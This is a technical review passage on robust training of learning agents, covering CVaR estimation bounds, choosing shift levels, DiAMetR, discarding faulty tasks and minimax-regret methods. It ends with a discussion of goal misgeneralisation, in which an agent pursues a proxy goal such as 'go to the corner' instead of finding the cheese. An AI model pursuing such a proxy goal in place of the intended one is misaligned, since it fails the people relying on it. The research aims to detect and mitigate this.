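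| Method | Samples needed | With $d$ = 1,000, $k$ = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022 | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2+dk/\varepsilon$ | 1,110,000 |
| Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023 | $d/\varepsilon^4+k/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,010,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 110,000 |

In this example a single distribution would need 100,000 samples, so the other 99 distributions add only 10%. The term $k/\varepsilon^2$ is roughly the total number of samples needed to measure the classifier's loss on each distribution to within ε. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same rate at the same time and concluded that learning many distributions is no harder than learning one, which is fair as long as $k$ is not much larger than $d$.

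Adaptive sampling helps because nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 89 take 100 samples to learn, ten take 1,000 and one takes 10,000, and that data from one task do not help with another. A learner that must choose all its sample sizes at the start has to draw 10,000 from every task, a million in total. If it can sample in three rounds, it draws 100 from every task, then 1,000 from each of the eleven it has not yet learned, then 10,000 from the last one, for a total of 31,000. With two rounds it has to skip one of these steps, and the total is at least 110,000.

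*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) uses this kind of construction to prove how many rounds a learner needs. If some classifier makes no errors on any task, $r$ rounds require about $dk^{c/r}/\varepsilon$ samples, where $c$ is between 1 and 2. Three rounds reduce the factor $k$ to $\sqrt k$, but reaching the optimal rate takes about $\log k$ rounds. The algorithm trains a classifier in each round, raises the weights of the tasks on which that classifier did badly, and finally combines all the classifiers by majority vote. On every task, more than half of the classifiers are accurate.

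In the more realistic case where no classifier is perfect, they achieve the optimal rate in about $\sqrt k$ rounds, while Zhang and colleagues' algorithm needs about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 tasks and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 10 rounds against 46,000, again ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. The difference would matter if each round meant collecting new data with physical robots.

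These results do not carry over directly to neural-network agents. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues relies on a solver that finds the best classifier for any weighted dataset, and gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to find it. The algorithm also returns a randomised classifier, which draws one of several classifiers for each prediction. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a single classifier from the class can take $dk/\varepsilon^2$ samples, as many as equal sampling needs. The DRATS theorem has a similar limitation, because it bounds only an average over many agents.

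### New draws from the training distribution

Training tasks are often sampled from a larger distribution, for example by randomising body masses. The mean loss over the worst tasks in the sample then only estimates the CVaR over the whole distribution. The estimation error can be derived from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

Take an agent that nobody has trained on these tasks, let its losses lie between 0 and 1, and hold the threshold ξ at the true quantile. The estimate is ξ plus the average of $X/\alpha$ over $n$ tasks, where $X=\max(L-\xi,0)$. Since $X$ is never above 1, $X^2\le X$, and therefore

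$$\mathrm{Var}(X)\le \mathbb{E}[X^2]\le\mathbb{E}[X]=\alpha\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\xi)\le\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha .$$

Dividing $X$ by α divides its variance by $\alpha^2$, and averaging over $n$ tasks divides it by $n$. The standard error of the estimate is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}{\alpha n}} .$$

The error depends on $\alpha n$, the expected number of sampled tasks in the tail. Estimating a tail mean to a given accuracy takes about $1/\alpha$ times as many tasks as estimating an ordinary mean. In practice, the threshold is also estimated from the sample. This has little effect on the variance, because the formula is flat near its minimum. It does make the estimate slightly too low on average, because the threshold is chosen to minimise the formula on that particular sample.

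With 1,000 tasks and α = 0.01, only ten tasks are in the tail. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of all tasks, with a loss of 1, and has no loss on the rest. Its CVaR is 0.5, since failures make up half of the worst 1%. A sample of 1,000 tasks contains five failures on average, but about one sample in eight contains two or fewer. In those samples, the estimated CVaR is 0.2 or lower.

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, prove a bound with the same dependence on CVaR and $\alpha n$. Write $C$ for the true CVaR, $\hat C$ for the estimate and $u=\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha n)$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

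$$C-\hat C\ \le\ \max\Big\{\sqrt{\tfrac{12}{5}\,C\,u},\ 3u\Big\}+C\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{u}{2}}+\tfrac{u}{3}\Big).$$

Earlier bounds had the full range of the loss under the square root in place of $C$, so the new bound is tighter for agents that do well even in the tail. At 95% confidence, it allows the following errors.

| Tasks in the tail | Total tasks at α = 0.01 | Error if the true CVaR is 0.5 | Error if the true CVaR is 0.1 |
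|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

An error above 1 makes the bound useless, because no loss is higher than 1. The requirements are stricter if losses have no upper limit, as with some returns in reinforcement learning. For losses whose tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution, Mhammedi and colleagues prove a bound whose main error term scales as $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$ instead of $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, which makes the term ten times larger at α = 0.01. They conjecture that the $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ rate holds for these losses too.

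Many meta-learning experiments have very few tasks by this standard. The mini-ImageNet comparison had eight training tasks and four test tasks, so at α = 0.5 the tail contained four training tasks and two test tasks. Lv and colleagues also tested agents that steer a simulated point to 80 random goals, again at α = 0.5. The mean tail return was −29.2 for MAML, −28.9 for the two-stage filter and −28.4 for the version with the kernel quantile, but each figure varied by about one point between training runs. They did not report worst-task returns because these fluctuated too much.

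### The cost of choosing an agent

The bound above does not apply to the tasks used in training, because the learner picked its agent for doing well on them. Suppose it picks the best of $M$ policies. To be safe, the bound has to hold for all of them at once. If it fails for each policy with probability at most $\delta/M$, it fails for at least one with probability at most $\delta$. Using $\delta/M$ in place of $\delta$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)$. For a million policies, $\ln M$ is 13.8, while $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the table above is 3.7, so the learner needs almost five times as many tasks for the same error.

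A neural network has infinitely many parameter settings, so counting policies doesn't work. PAC-Bayesian bounds instead consider an agent whose parameters come from a probability distribution ρ. The designer fixes another distribution, $\rho_0$, before seeing any tasks, and $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\rho_0)$ takes the place of $\ln M$. If $\rho_0$ is uniform over a million policies and training settles on one, the divergence is again 13.8. Mhammedi and colleagues bound the excess of the average CVaR over its estimate by terms of order

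$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat C K}{\alpha n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{K}{\alpha n},$$

where $K$ is the divergence plus a small logarithmic term. The second term has a coefficient of 5.4. If $K$ is 1,000, the bound stays above the maximum loss until there are more than 5,400 tasks in the tail, which means 540,000 tasks at α = 0.01.

Testing the finished agent on fresh tasks avoids this extra term, because those tasks did not influence the choice of agent. If the designers use the fresh tasks to choose among ten versions of the agent, $M$ is only 10 and the extra term is 2.3.

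### Rare kinds of task

A sample may also miss some kinds of task. If a kind makes up one task in a thousand, 1,000 independent draws miss it with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. Another 37% of samples contain it exactly once. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 3,000 draws.

How much a rare kind of task can affect the CVaR depends on α. A kind with frequency 0.001 makes up at most a tenth of the tail at α = 0.01, so if losses lie between 0 and 1, it can raise the CVaR by at most 0.1. But it can raise the worst-case loss from 0 to 1. A sufficiently rare kind would probably not appear in a finite sample, so no such sample can rule out a high worst-case loss over the training distribution without further assumptions.

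Kinds of task that are individually rare can together make up much of the tail. Suppose there are 100 such kinds, each with frequency 0.001. A training sample of 1,000 tasks misses about 37 of them on average, and these make up 3.7% of the distribution. If the agent fails on all of the missing kinds, they fill most of the tail at α = 0.05, but the training losses include none of these failures. A fresh sample of 1,000 tasks would contain about 37 tasks of the missing kinds, which is another reason to estimate the tail on new tasks, even if each kind is too rare to study by itself.

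If the designers know that a rare kind of task exists, they can add it to the list as a task of its own and collect data for it directly. The list-based bounds then apply to it, however rarely it occurs.

### Shifted task distributions

An estimate of CVaR also covers shifts in the task distribution, because CVaR bounds the expected loss under every mixture $q$ within the density-ratio limit. Adding the sampling error gives

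$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\ \le\ \hat C+\text{sampling error}$$

for all such mixtures at once. For example, suppose a finished agent has an estimated CVaR of 0.20 at α = 0.05 on 10,000 fresh tasks, 500 of them in the tail. The bound of Mhammedi and colleagues contains the true CVaR on both sides, and the largest value that satisfies it at 95% confidence is 0.29. The agent's expected loss is then at most 0.29 under every mixture that makes no task more than 20 times as common.

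Lv and colleagues give a different bound for tail training, which turns out to have no content at the settings they use. With α as the tail fraction, $n$ tasks, a maximum loss of $L_{\max}$ and a variance $V$ among the tail losses, their theorem is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}L_{\max}^2+V\Big)}+\frac{2L_{\max}\ln(1/\delta)}{3\alpha n}+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}L_{\max}.$$

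The two middle terms shrink as the number of tasks grows, but the last one does not. At the tail fractions used in the main experiments, it equals $L_{\max}$ (α = 0.5) and $2.33\,L_{\max}$ (α = 0.3). For any α up to 0.5, the theorem therefore only bounds the CVaR by a value at least as large as the maximum loss, which no agent's CVaR can exceed anyway.

The constant comes from the definition of $\hat R$, which adds up the losses of the tail tasks and divides by the size of the whole batch. With α = 0.5 and a true tail loss of 0.2, $\hat R$ is close to 0.1 however large the batch is. To cover the difference, the proof assumes that every task in the batch could be in the tail with the maximum loss. Dividing by $\alpha n$ instead of $n$ removes the constant and leaves only the error from comparing the correctly scaled tail loss with its expectation, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. This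 version still assumes that the learner has access to the true quantile and that the agent doesn't depend on the sampled tasks.

Lv and colleagues also use the theorem to argue for more accurate quantile estimates, which they say give a more precise variance $V$. But $V$ is at most $L_{\max}^2/4$, and no value in that range can offset the constant. The case for the kernel quantile therefore depends on their measurements.

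Wang and colleagues prove a bound for their learned task generator that does include a cost for choosing the agent. It assumes a uniform initial distribution and a generator that is already trained. The error after $n$ training tasks is at most

$$\Upsilon\left(\frac{D\ln(2en/D)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8},$$

where $D$ is the pseudo-dimension of the agents' losses, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions, and Υ depends on the complexity of the task space. If $D$ is 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the bracket raised to the power 3/8 is 0.71 with 10,000 tasks and 0.17 with a million, before multiplication by Υ. Eventually, halving the error takes more than six times as many tasks, compared with four times under a square-root rate. The bound also covers only the distribution that the generator produces, whereas a bound on CVaR covers every mixture within the density-ratio limit.

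All of these bounds need samples from the training distribution or from a distribution with a known relation to it. Sometimes designers can test only in a simulator and know only roughly how it differs from real use. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives bounds for this case, given a limit on the difference between the two distributions. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that, for every threshold, the share of tasks with a loss above it is at most $h$ higher in use than in the simulator. The expected excess in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is then at most $h$ higher in use, so the CVaR is at most $h/\alpha$ higher. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a discrepancy of one percentage point can add 0.2 to the CVaR, and running more simulations does not reduce this increase.

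The method accounts for sampling error by adding $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the discrepancy. With 10,000 simulated tasks and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.012, which can add another 0.24 to the CVaR at α = 0.05. In the example above, which had no discrepancy, the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues allowed an error of only 0.09 for the same number of tasks. The designers also have to justify their value of $h$ with evidence from real use, because simulated tasks alone cannot show how much the simulator differs from real use.

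## Choosing how much shift to prepare for

A bound on CVaR covers only the mixtures that α allows, and designers usually have to choose α before they know how the task mixture will change. If α is too large, the uncertainty set leaves out mixtures that the agent will meet. If it is too small, the agent performs worse on common tasks in exchange for better performance on rare ones, as when Task-Robust MAML lost seven points of mean accuracy on the twenty-character problems.

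### Where the preference flips

For any α of at least 0.1, policy A's tail in the ten-task example contains all of task 10, with a loss of 10, and a share α − 0.1 of the easy tasks, with a loss of 1, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(A)=\frac{0.1\times 10+(\alpha-0.1)\times 1}{\alpha}=1+\frac{0.9}{\alpha}.$$

This equals policy B's constant 2.5 when 0.9/α = 1.5, which gives the tie at α = 0.6 noted earlier. B is better at any smaller α. A designer can therefore choose between these policies without an exact α, by judging whether task 10 could become more than 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as common. B becomes better above a radius of 0.049 for a chi-square ball and 0.021 for a KL ball. At both radii, the adversary can put at most one sixth of the weight on task 10.

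A very small α can be a poor choice even when the hard task matters. Suppose a third policy has a loss of 1 on the nine easy tasks and 2.6 on task 10. Min-max training still selects B, whose loss is 0.1 lower on task 10 but 1.5 higher on each of the others. Under CVaR, the third policy is better for every α above about 0.107.

The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an inventory example in which the robust solution for one set is less robust than the ordinary average-cost solution when robustness is measured with a different set.

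### Training for several levels of shift

*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiAMetR, a method that trains nine agents for different amounts of shift and chooses among them after deployment. This avoids committing to one amount in advance.

The first agent is an ordinary RL² agent. Each of the other eight trains against an adversary that raises the probability of tasks on which the agent earns low returns, subject to a limit $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\le r$. In one version, the adversary reweights 200 sampled training tasks, and $r$ increases from 0 for the first agent to 0.4 for the last in steps of 0.05. In the ten-task example, a limit of 0.05 would let the adversary put 22% of the weight on task 10, which is already enough to favour B. A limit of 0.4 would allow 52%, about the same as CVaR at α = 0.2.

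A second version can produce tasks outside the training distribution. A generative model learns to represent each task as a short vector and to turn vectors back into reward functions or dynamics. The adversary then shifts the distribution of these vectors, with $r$ up to 0.8. The researchers built knowledge of the problem into the generative model, for example that wind adds a constant push to the robot's movement. A generic reward model without such structure gave worse results, so the method's ability to go beyond the training tasks depends partly on designers knowing how tasks differ.

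After deployment, DiAMetR runs 250 trials of one or two episodes, each on a new task from the unknown test distribution. It treats the choice of agent as a bandit problem, in which each trial reveals only the return of the agent that ran. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard bandit rule, to run promising agents more often while still trying the others as long as their returns are uncertain.

The main experiments covered four simulated problems: walking to a hidden goal, steering through wind, finding an object with a gripper and pushing a block. In one walking test, training goals were up to 0.5 units from the start and test goals were in rings up to 0.7 units away. In another, training goals could be distant, but fewer than 1% fell in the outermost test ring. DiAMetR matched or beat RL², VariBAD and HyperX (a method with extra exploration during training) on the training distribution. It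 did better than all three under shift, and its lead grew with the size of the shift.

The other methods also received 250 trials for fine-tuning but barely improved. They had needed 37,500 trials for their original training, so the comparison mainly shows that choosing among trained agents takes far less data than retraining one.

Choosing a robustness level after deployment generally worked better than fixing a middle level in advance, and the most robust agent did badly when the shift was small. But when the reward measured distance to the goal at every step, the fixed middle level did about as well.

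The uncertainty sets do not guarantee these results. A test distribution confined to a ring gives zero probability to goals that are common in training, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ infinite and puts the distribution outside all nine sets. Ajay and colleagues also tried training each agent mainly on tasks that the previous one had not covered. This variant succeeded on nearly every task when the test goals lay in separate rings, but did no better than RL² when the goals filled whole discs.

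### What a wrong level costs

Ajay and colleagues derive how much preparing for the wrong shift increases an agent's regret in a simpler search problem. The agent looks for a goal hidden in one of many cells, and its regret is the expected number of searches needed to find the goal, which equals one over the probability that a search ends there. When the goal distribution is known, the best agent visits each cell in proportion to the square root of the probability that the goal is in that cell.

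Suppose there are 100 cells, and 99% of training goals are in 20 of them. The table applies their formula to three agents, each trained for a different share of goals in the other 80 cells.

| Share of rare goals the agent prepared for | Searches if the share stays at 1% | Searches if it is 21% | Searches if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 119 | 387 |
| 21% | 42 | 65 | 134 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

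Preparing for a moderate shift adds 13 searches if the mixture stays the same, and saves 54 or 253 if it shifts. Preparing for the largest shift more than triples the number of searches if the mixture stays the same. When rare goals are rare enough in training, the excess grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the prepared and actual levels. A finer grid of levels therefore reduces the excess, but it also gives the bandit more agents to try.

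Each of the nine walking agents took 15.2 million steps to train, about 137 million in total. They can train in parallel, which mainly requires more memory. The 250 selection trials took 100,000 steps for the walking robot and 30,000 for a simple point robot. Conventional reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to solve new tasks with the point robot. However, unsuitable agents act in the real environment during selection, and the method assumes that the test distribution stays fixed.

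The bandit also maximises the mean return, so it does not protect people who face rare hard tasks. If task 10 still makes up a tenth of tasks in use, the bandit settles on policy A, as average training does. Near the crossing point, it is slow to identify the better policy. If task 10 makes up a fifth of tasks, A's mean loss is 2.8 and B's is 2.5, and after 144 trials of A the standard error is still 0.3, as large as the difference. Choosing the wrong policy then raises the mean loss by only 0.3.

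### Later versions of the idea

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used a similar selection scheme on a real four-legged robot. They compute CVaR over runs in one training environment, not over tasks, and constrain it while maximising mean return. They trained policies at five values of α, plus one for average return, all in simulation on flat ground. In eight altered simulations, the smallest α did best in settings such as delayed commands, α = 0.25 did best with changed friction, and the average-return policy did best on a slope.

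The table shows how often three of the policies succeeded on the real robot and which of them the bandit chose.

| Ground | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | Average training | Bandit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 100% | 100% | Average training |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% | α = 0.25 |
| Turf over hidden cones | 85% | 60% | 55% | Split between α = 0.25 and average training |

The bandit settled within about two minutes on flat ground and the ramp. On the turf, it ruled out the policy that stayed upright most often, because that policy moved cautiously and earned the least reward per second. Zeng and Dixit list this as a limitation. A bandit that scored each policy by its tail return would address this limitation, but would need more trials to estimate the tail.

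*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) replaces the set of separate models with a single model that takes the CVaR level as an input. The operator can set the level at test time, which removes the trial period but requires knowing what level is appropriate.

### Faulty tasks in the tail

Mislabelled data and impossible tasks can dominate a small tail because their losses are high. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) saw this in *DORO* with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. CVaR training was unstable and less accurate than training on the average loss, even for the worst demographic group. After they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, CVaR training became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels brought the problem back.

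Their remedy is to discard the worst share κ of the data before taking the tail. In terms of the quantiles $v_u$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\kappa)}\int_{\kappa}^{\kappa+\alpha(1-\kappa)}v_u\,du .$$

In each batch, the algorithm sorts the losses, drops the highest fraction κ of them and applies the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to the rest. The dropped examples can return in a later batch if their losses fall.

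For example, take 100 equally likely tasks, of which nine are hard and one is faulty. The last three columns give the CVaR at α = 0.1 after discarding different shares.

| Policy | Loss on 90 ordinary tasks | Loss on 9 hard tasks | Loss on the faulty task | None discarded | Worst 1% discarded | Worst 10% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 100 | 19 | 9.2 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 12.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
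| F | 4 | 4 | 80 | 11.6 | 4 | 4 |

CVaR without discarding selects F, which is worse than B on all 99 genuine tasks but fits the faulty one slightly better. Discarding 1% of tasks gives B. Discarding 10% also removes the hard tasks, so CVaR selects A and the protection is lost.

The theory requires κ to be at least the true share of faulty data, but that share is rarely known. If the condition holds, the loss on any group with a share of at least α is at most the larger of three times the new objective and $(3\sigma/\alpha)\sqrt{\kappa/(1-\kappa)}$, where σ bounds the root-mean-square loss of every model the learner could choose. At α = 0.2 and κ = 0.01, the second term is about 1.5σ. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and one of those models has a loss of 1 on every example, then σ is 1. The bound at these values is then at least 1.5, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

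The experiments are more encouraging. These are worst-group accuracies, in per cent.

| Prediction problem | Average training | CVaR | CVaR after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Zhai and colleagues chose α, κ and the final model using validation data with group labels. They found no satisfactory way to choose the model without these labels, and picking the one with the lowest validation CVaR worked poorly. Discarding also adds a setting to tune, and this extra tuning may account for some of the improvement.

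*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the filtering algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. The smallest group in CelebA made up 0.8% of the data, so a discard share of 1%, which the researchers used in several tests, could in principle have removed the whole group.

With a simulator, designers can inspect the discarded tasks, or train an agent on just one of them to see whether that task is solvable. (Measuring regret instead of loss is another remedy for unsolvable tasks.) They can also report how discarding tasks affects the risk of missing the performance guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) drops the worst 0, 5 or 10 sampled environments and, for each resulting guarantee, bounds the risk that performance in a new environment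 falls short of it.

### Setting α from a stated worry

When the concern is a group of tasks of known size, α can be calculated, but its value depends on which loss needs to be bounded. Suppose mountain roads make up 5% of training tasks. To bound the mean loss on those roads, α must be at most 0.05. If mountain roads instead rise to 20% of tasks after launch, and the mix of mountain roads stays the same, no task becomes more than four times as common, so α = 0.25 is enough to bound the mean loss over all tasks.

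Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest using the size of a known group as a guide to the size of unknown ones. In data on 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, they set α to the share of the smallest racial group aged 50 or over, which was 5%. The four dose-prediction models they compared had similar losses to one another at every α, but the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average.

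The α that matches the shift of concern may not be the best one for training. On CelebA, CVaR training with discarding gave the highest worst-group accuracy at α = 0.25, about thirty times the smallest group's share. With a smaller α, training uses fewer examples from each batch, and a higher proportion of them are faulty. By contrast, *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) found that worst-group performance improved as α fell to 0.05, the lowest value tested, in a simulation with a 5% minority and no faulty data. Overall performance fell slightly. It therefore seems sensible to choose α for evaluation based on the shift of concern, and to tune the training value separately.

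Designers who don't have a group size in mind can start from the highest loss they would accept. Li and colleagues define α\* as the smallest α at which the CVaR stays within that limit. If the limit is 3 in the ten-task example, policy A meets it when 1 + 0.9/α ≤ 3, so its α\* is 0.45. Its mean loss is acceptable for any group that makes up at least 45% of tasks, whereas policy B meets the limit for groups of every size. People who know the application can then judge whether groups smaller than 45% matter.

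Comparing trained models over a range of α can also reveal differences that average loss does not show. Li and colleagues tested four satellite-image classifiers that were about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. Different models had the best average loss and the best tail loss. On images from 2016–2018, the model with the best tail loss had the highest accuracy overall (56%, against 51–53% for the others) and in Africa, the hardest region (38%, against 31–33%).

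Statistical methods can set the size of the ambiguity set automatically, but they usually solve a narrower problem than choosing how much shift to prepare for. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a radius large enough that, with a chosen probability, the set contains the distribution behind the sample. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) picks a radius by checking how often the robust bound holds in test batches. Neither method can account for a later shift that the available data do not reflect. Choosing α by the mean loss on held-out training tasks is even worse, because it favours average performance on the old mixture.

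*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) accepts that choosing an uncertainty set takes some prior knowledge of the shift, and suggests training policies for several sets and comparing them in test environments. Designers still need some idea of what could change to decide which test environments to build.

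## Measuring regret instead of loss, and the link to unintended goals

Discarding the worst tasks stops impossible ones from dominating a small tail, but the designer has to know roughly how many tasks are impossible. An alternative is to measure regret instead of loss, where regret is how far the agent's expected return falls short of the best achievable on the same task. Every agent has zero regret on an impossible task, so worst-case training ignores it. Regret is also useful against goal misgeneralisation, because a capable agent with the wrong goal has high regret wherever that goal and the intended one require different behaviour.

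### An unsolvable task

Suppose three policies face three tasks with returns between 0 and 1, and no policy can earn anything on task 3.

| | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Return on task 3 | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy G | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Policy H | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Policy K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best achievable | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |

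All three policies have a worst return of 0. Training on worst-case return is therefore indifferent between H, which does fairly well on both solvable tasks, and K, which never achieves anything. Minimax regret instead solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\tau\ \big\{L(\theta,\tau)-L^*(\tau)\big\},\qquad L^*(\tau)=\min_{\theta'}L(\theta',\tau),$$

and selects H. Task 3 has no influence, because nobody can do better on it than anybody else.

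The subtracted term $L^*(\tau)$ does not depend on the agent. With fixed task weights, it only shifts the objective by a constant, so minimising average loss gives the same result as minimising average regret. The choice between loss and regret matters when the task weights depend on the agent's performance, as they do in worst-case training.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove a more general advantage of minimax regret. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and returns differ less within each class than between the two. If some policy succeeds on every solvable task, then so does every minimax-regret policy. This is because a policy that succeeds on every solvable task has a regret smaller than the gap between the classes, whereas failing on a solvable task gives a regret of at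 least that gap.

Neither of the other objectives has this property. In one of their examples, one policy returns 0 on both of two tasks, and another returns 100 and −1. Worst-case return favours the first policy, which solves neither task. In another example, a reliable policy returns 75 on each of five tasks, which counts as a success. Each of five specialists returns 0 on a different task and 100 on the other four. Whatever the task weights, at least one specialist has a mean return of 80 or more, so training on average return never selects the reliable policy. Minimax regret selects it because the reliable policy's worst regret is 25, while each specialist's is 100.

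But minimax regret does not enforce a minimum return. If the −1 in the two-task example were −50, minimax regret would still select the same policy, because its worst regret would be 50, compared with 100 for the alternative. A designer who cannot accept a return below some limit has to impose that limit separately.

### Adversaries that search for regret

Dennis and colleagues train another agent, the antagonist, to estimate the best achievable return, whereas DRATS uses a reference return. Their method, PAIRED, has three networks. The adversary builds a maze by choosing where to place the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls. The protagonist is the agent the designers want to train. It and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return. The algorithm updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise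 this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

Neither agent earns any reward in an unsolvable maze, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. If faster solutions earn more, the antagonist earns the most in easy mazes. The adversary therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, and the mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium, provided that the adversary and the antagonist coordinate on their best joint response to it. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, but PAIRED agents still outperformed the alternatives in experiments. On a hand-designed labyrinth not used in training, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, agents trained on worst-case return in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes in none. On another hard maze, the success rates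 were 18%, 0% and 0%.

PAIRED needs an adversary whose early, nearly random choices produce some solvable mazes. With a different way of placing objects, the agents learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps on average, instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that most of the early mazes were impossible, which left all three networks without a useful signal. The method also depends on the antagonist, because if both agents fail a solvable maze, its estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building more like it.

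If designers can describe the tasks by numbers, they can also use gradients to search for tasks with high regret. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) does this for tasks that share their dynamics and differ only in a known reward function, such as one that rewards a four-legged robot for matching a target velocity. The agent learns a model of the dynamics and adapts to a new reward function by training a policy inside the model. Its regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy that looked best in the model, with both returns measured in the real environment.

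The AdMRL algorithm trains on a task until it has a nearly optimal policy, then measures regret against that policy. It moves the task parameters in the direction that increases regret, collects data on the new task and corrects the model. The adapted policy changes with the task parameters. The implicit function theorem gives the rate of this change directly, so the algorithm doesn't have to differentiate through every adaptation step.

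After training on 20 tasks, AdMRL had a smaller worst regret than the same method with randomly sampled tasks. Random sampling worked well in the middle of the velocity range and badly at its edges, where the adversary soon found the hard tasks. AdMRL also had the smallest worst regret when velocity components ranged from −3 to 3 in training and from −5 to 5 in testing. It beat MAML and PEARL with far less data, but it receives each new task's reward function, which those two methods cannot use. The comparison with random sampling is therefore better evidence of the adversary's benefit.

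### Proxy goals and distinguishing tasks

A regret-seeking adversary may also find the rare tasks that reveal an unintended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find the cheese. It does worse when the cheese is somewhere else.

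"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal here. A proxy goal is a reward function that leads to much the same optimal behaviour as the true one in most training tasks, but to very different behaviour in some others. Tasks fall into two classes relative to a given proxy:

- In a non-distinguishing task, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such tasks never discourages pursuit of the proxy.
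- In a distinguishing task, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a constant $C$.

Distinguishing tasks make up a share $a$ of the tasks in training and a larger share $b$ of those in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call tasks "levels" and write α and β for these shares, but α here still means the tail fraction. The dangerous case is when $a$ is close to 0 and $b$ is close to 1. The designers do not need to know the proxy goal or which tasks are distinguishing.

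The constant $C$ also specifies what counts as a bad result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues required low reward in their definition of goal misgeneralisation but did not specify how low it had to be. Regret compares the agent's return with the best achievable return.

### Two theorems about proxy goals

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so both theorems consider policies within some error ε of the best value of their objective.

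The theorem about average training assumes returns between 0 and 1. If $a\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy whose average training return is within ε of the best, but which in use is optimal for the proxy goal and has a true return more than $bC$ below the best possible. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy on distinguishing tasks, even though this lowers its true return, and follows any proxy-optimal policy on all others. It loses no return on the non-distinguishing tasks and at most 1 on each distinguishing task. Distinguishing tasks make up a share $a$ of training, so its average shortfall is at most $a\le\varepsilon$.

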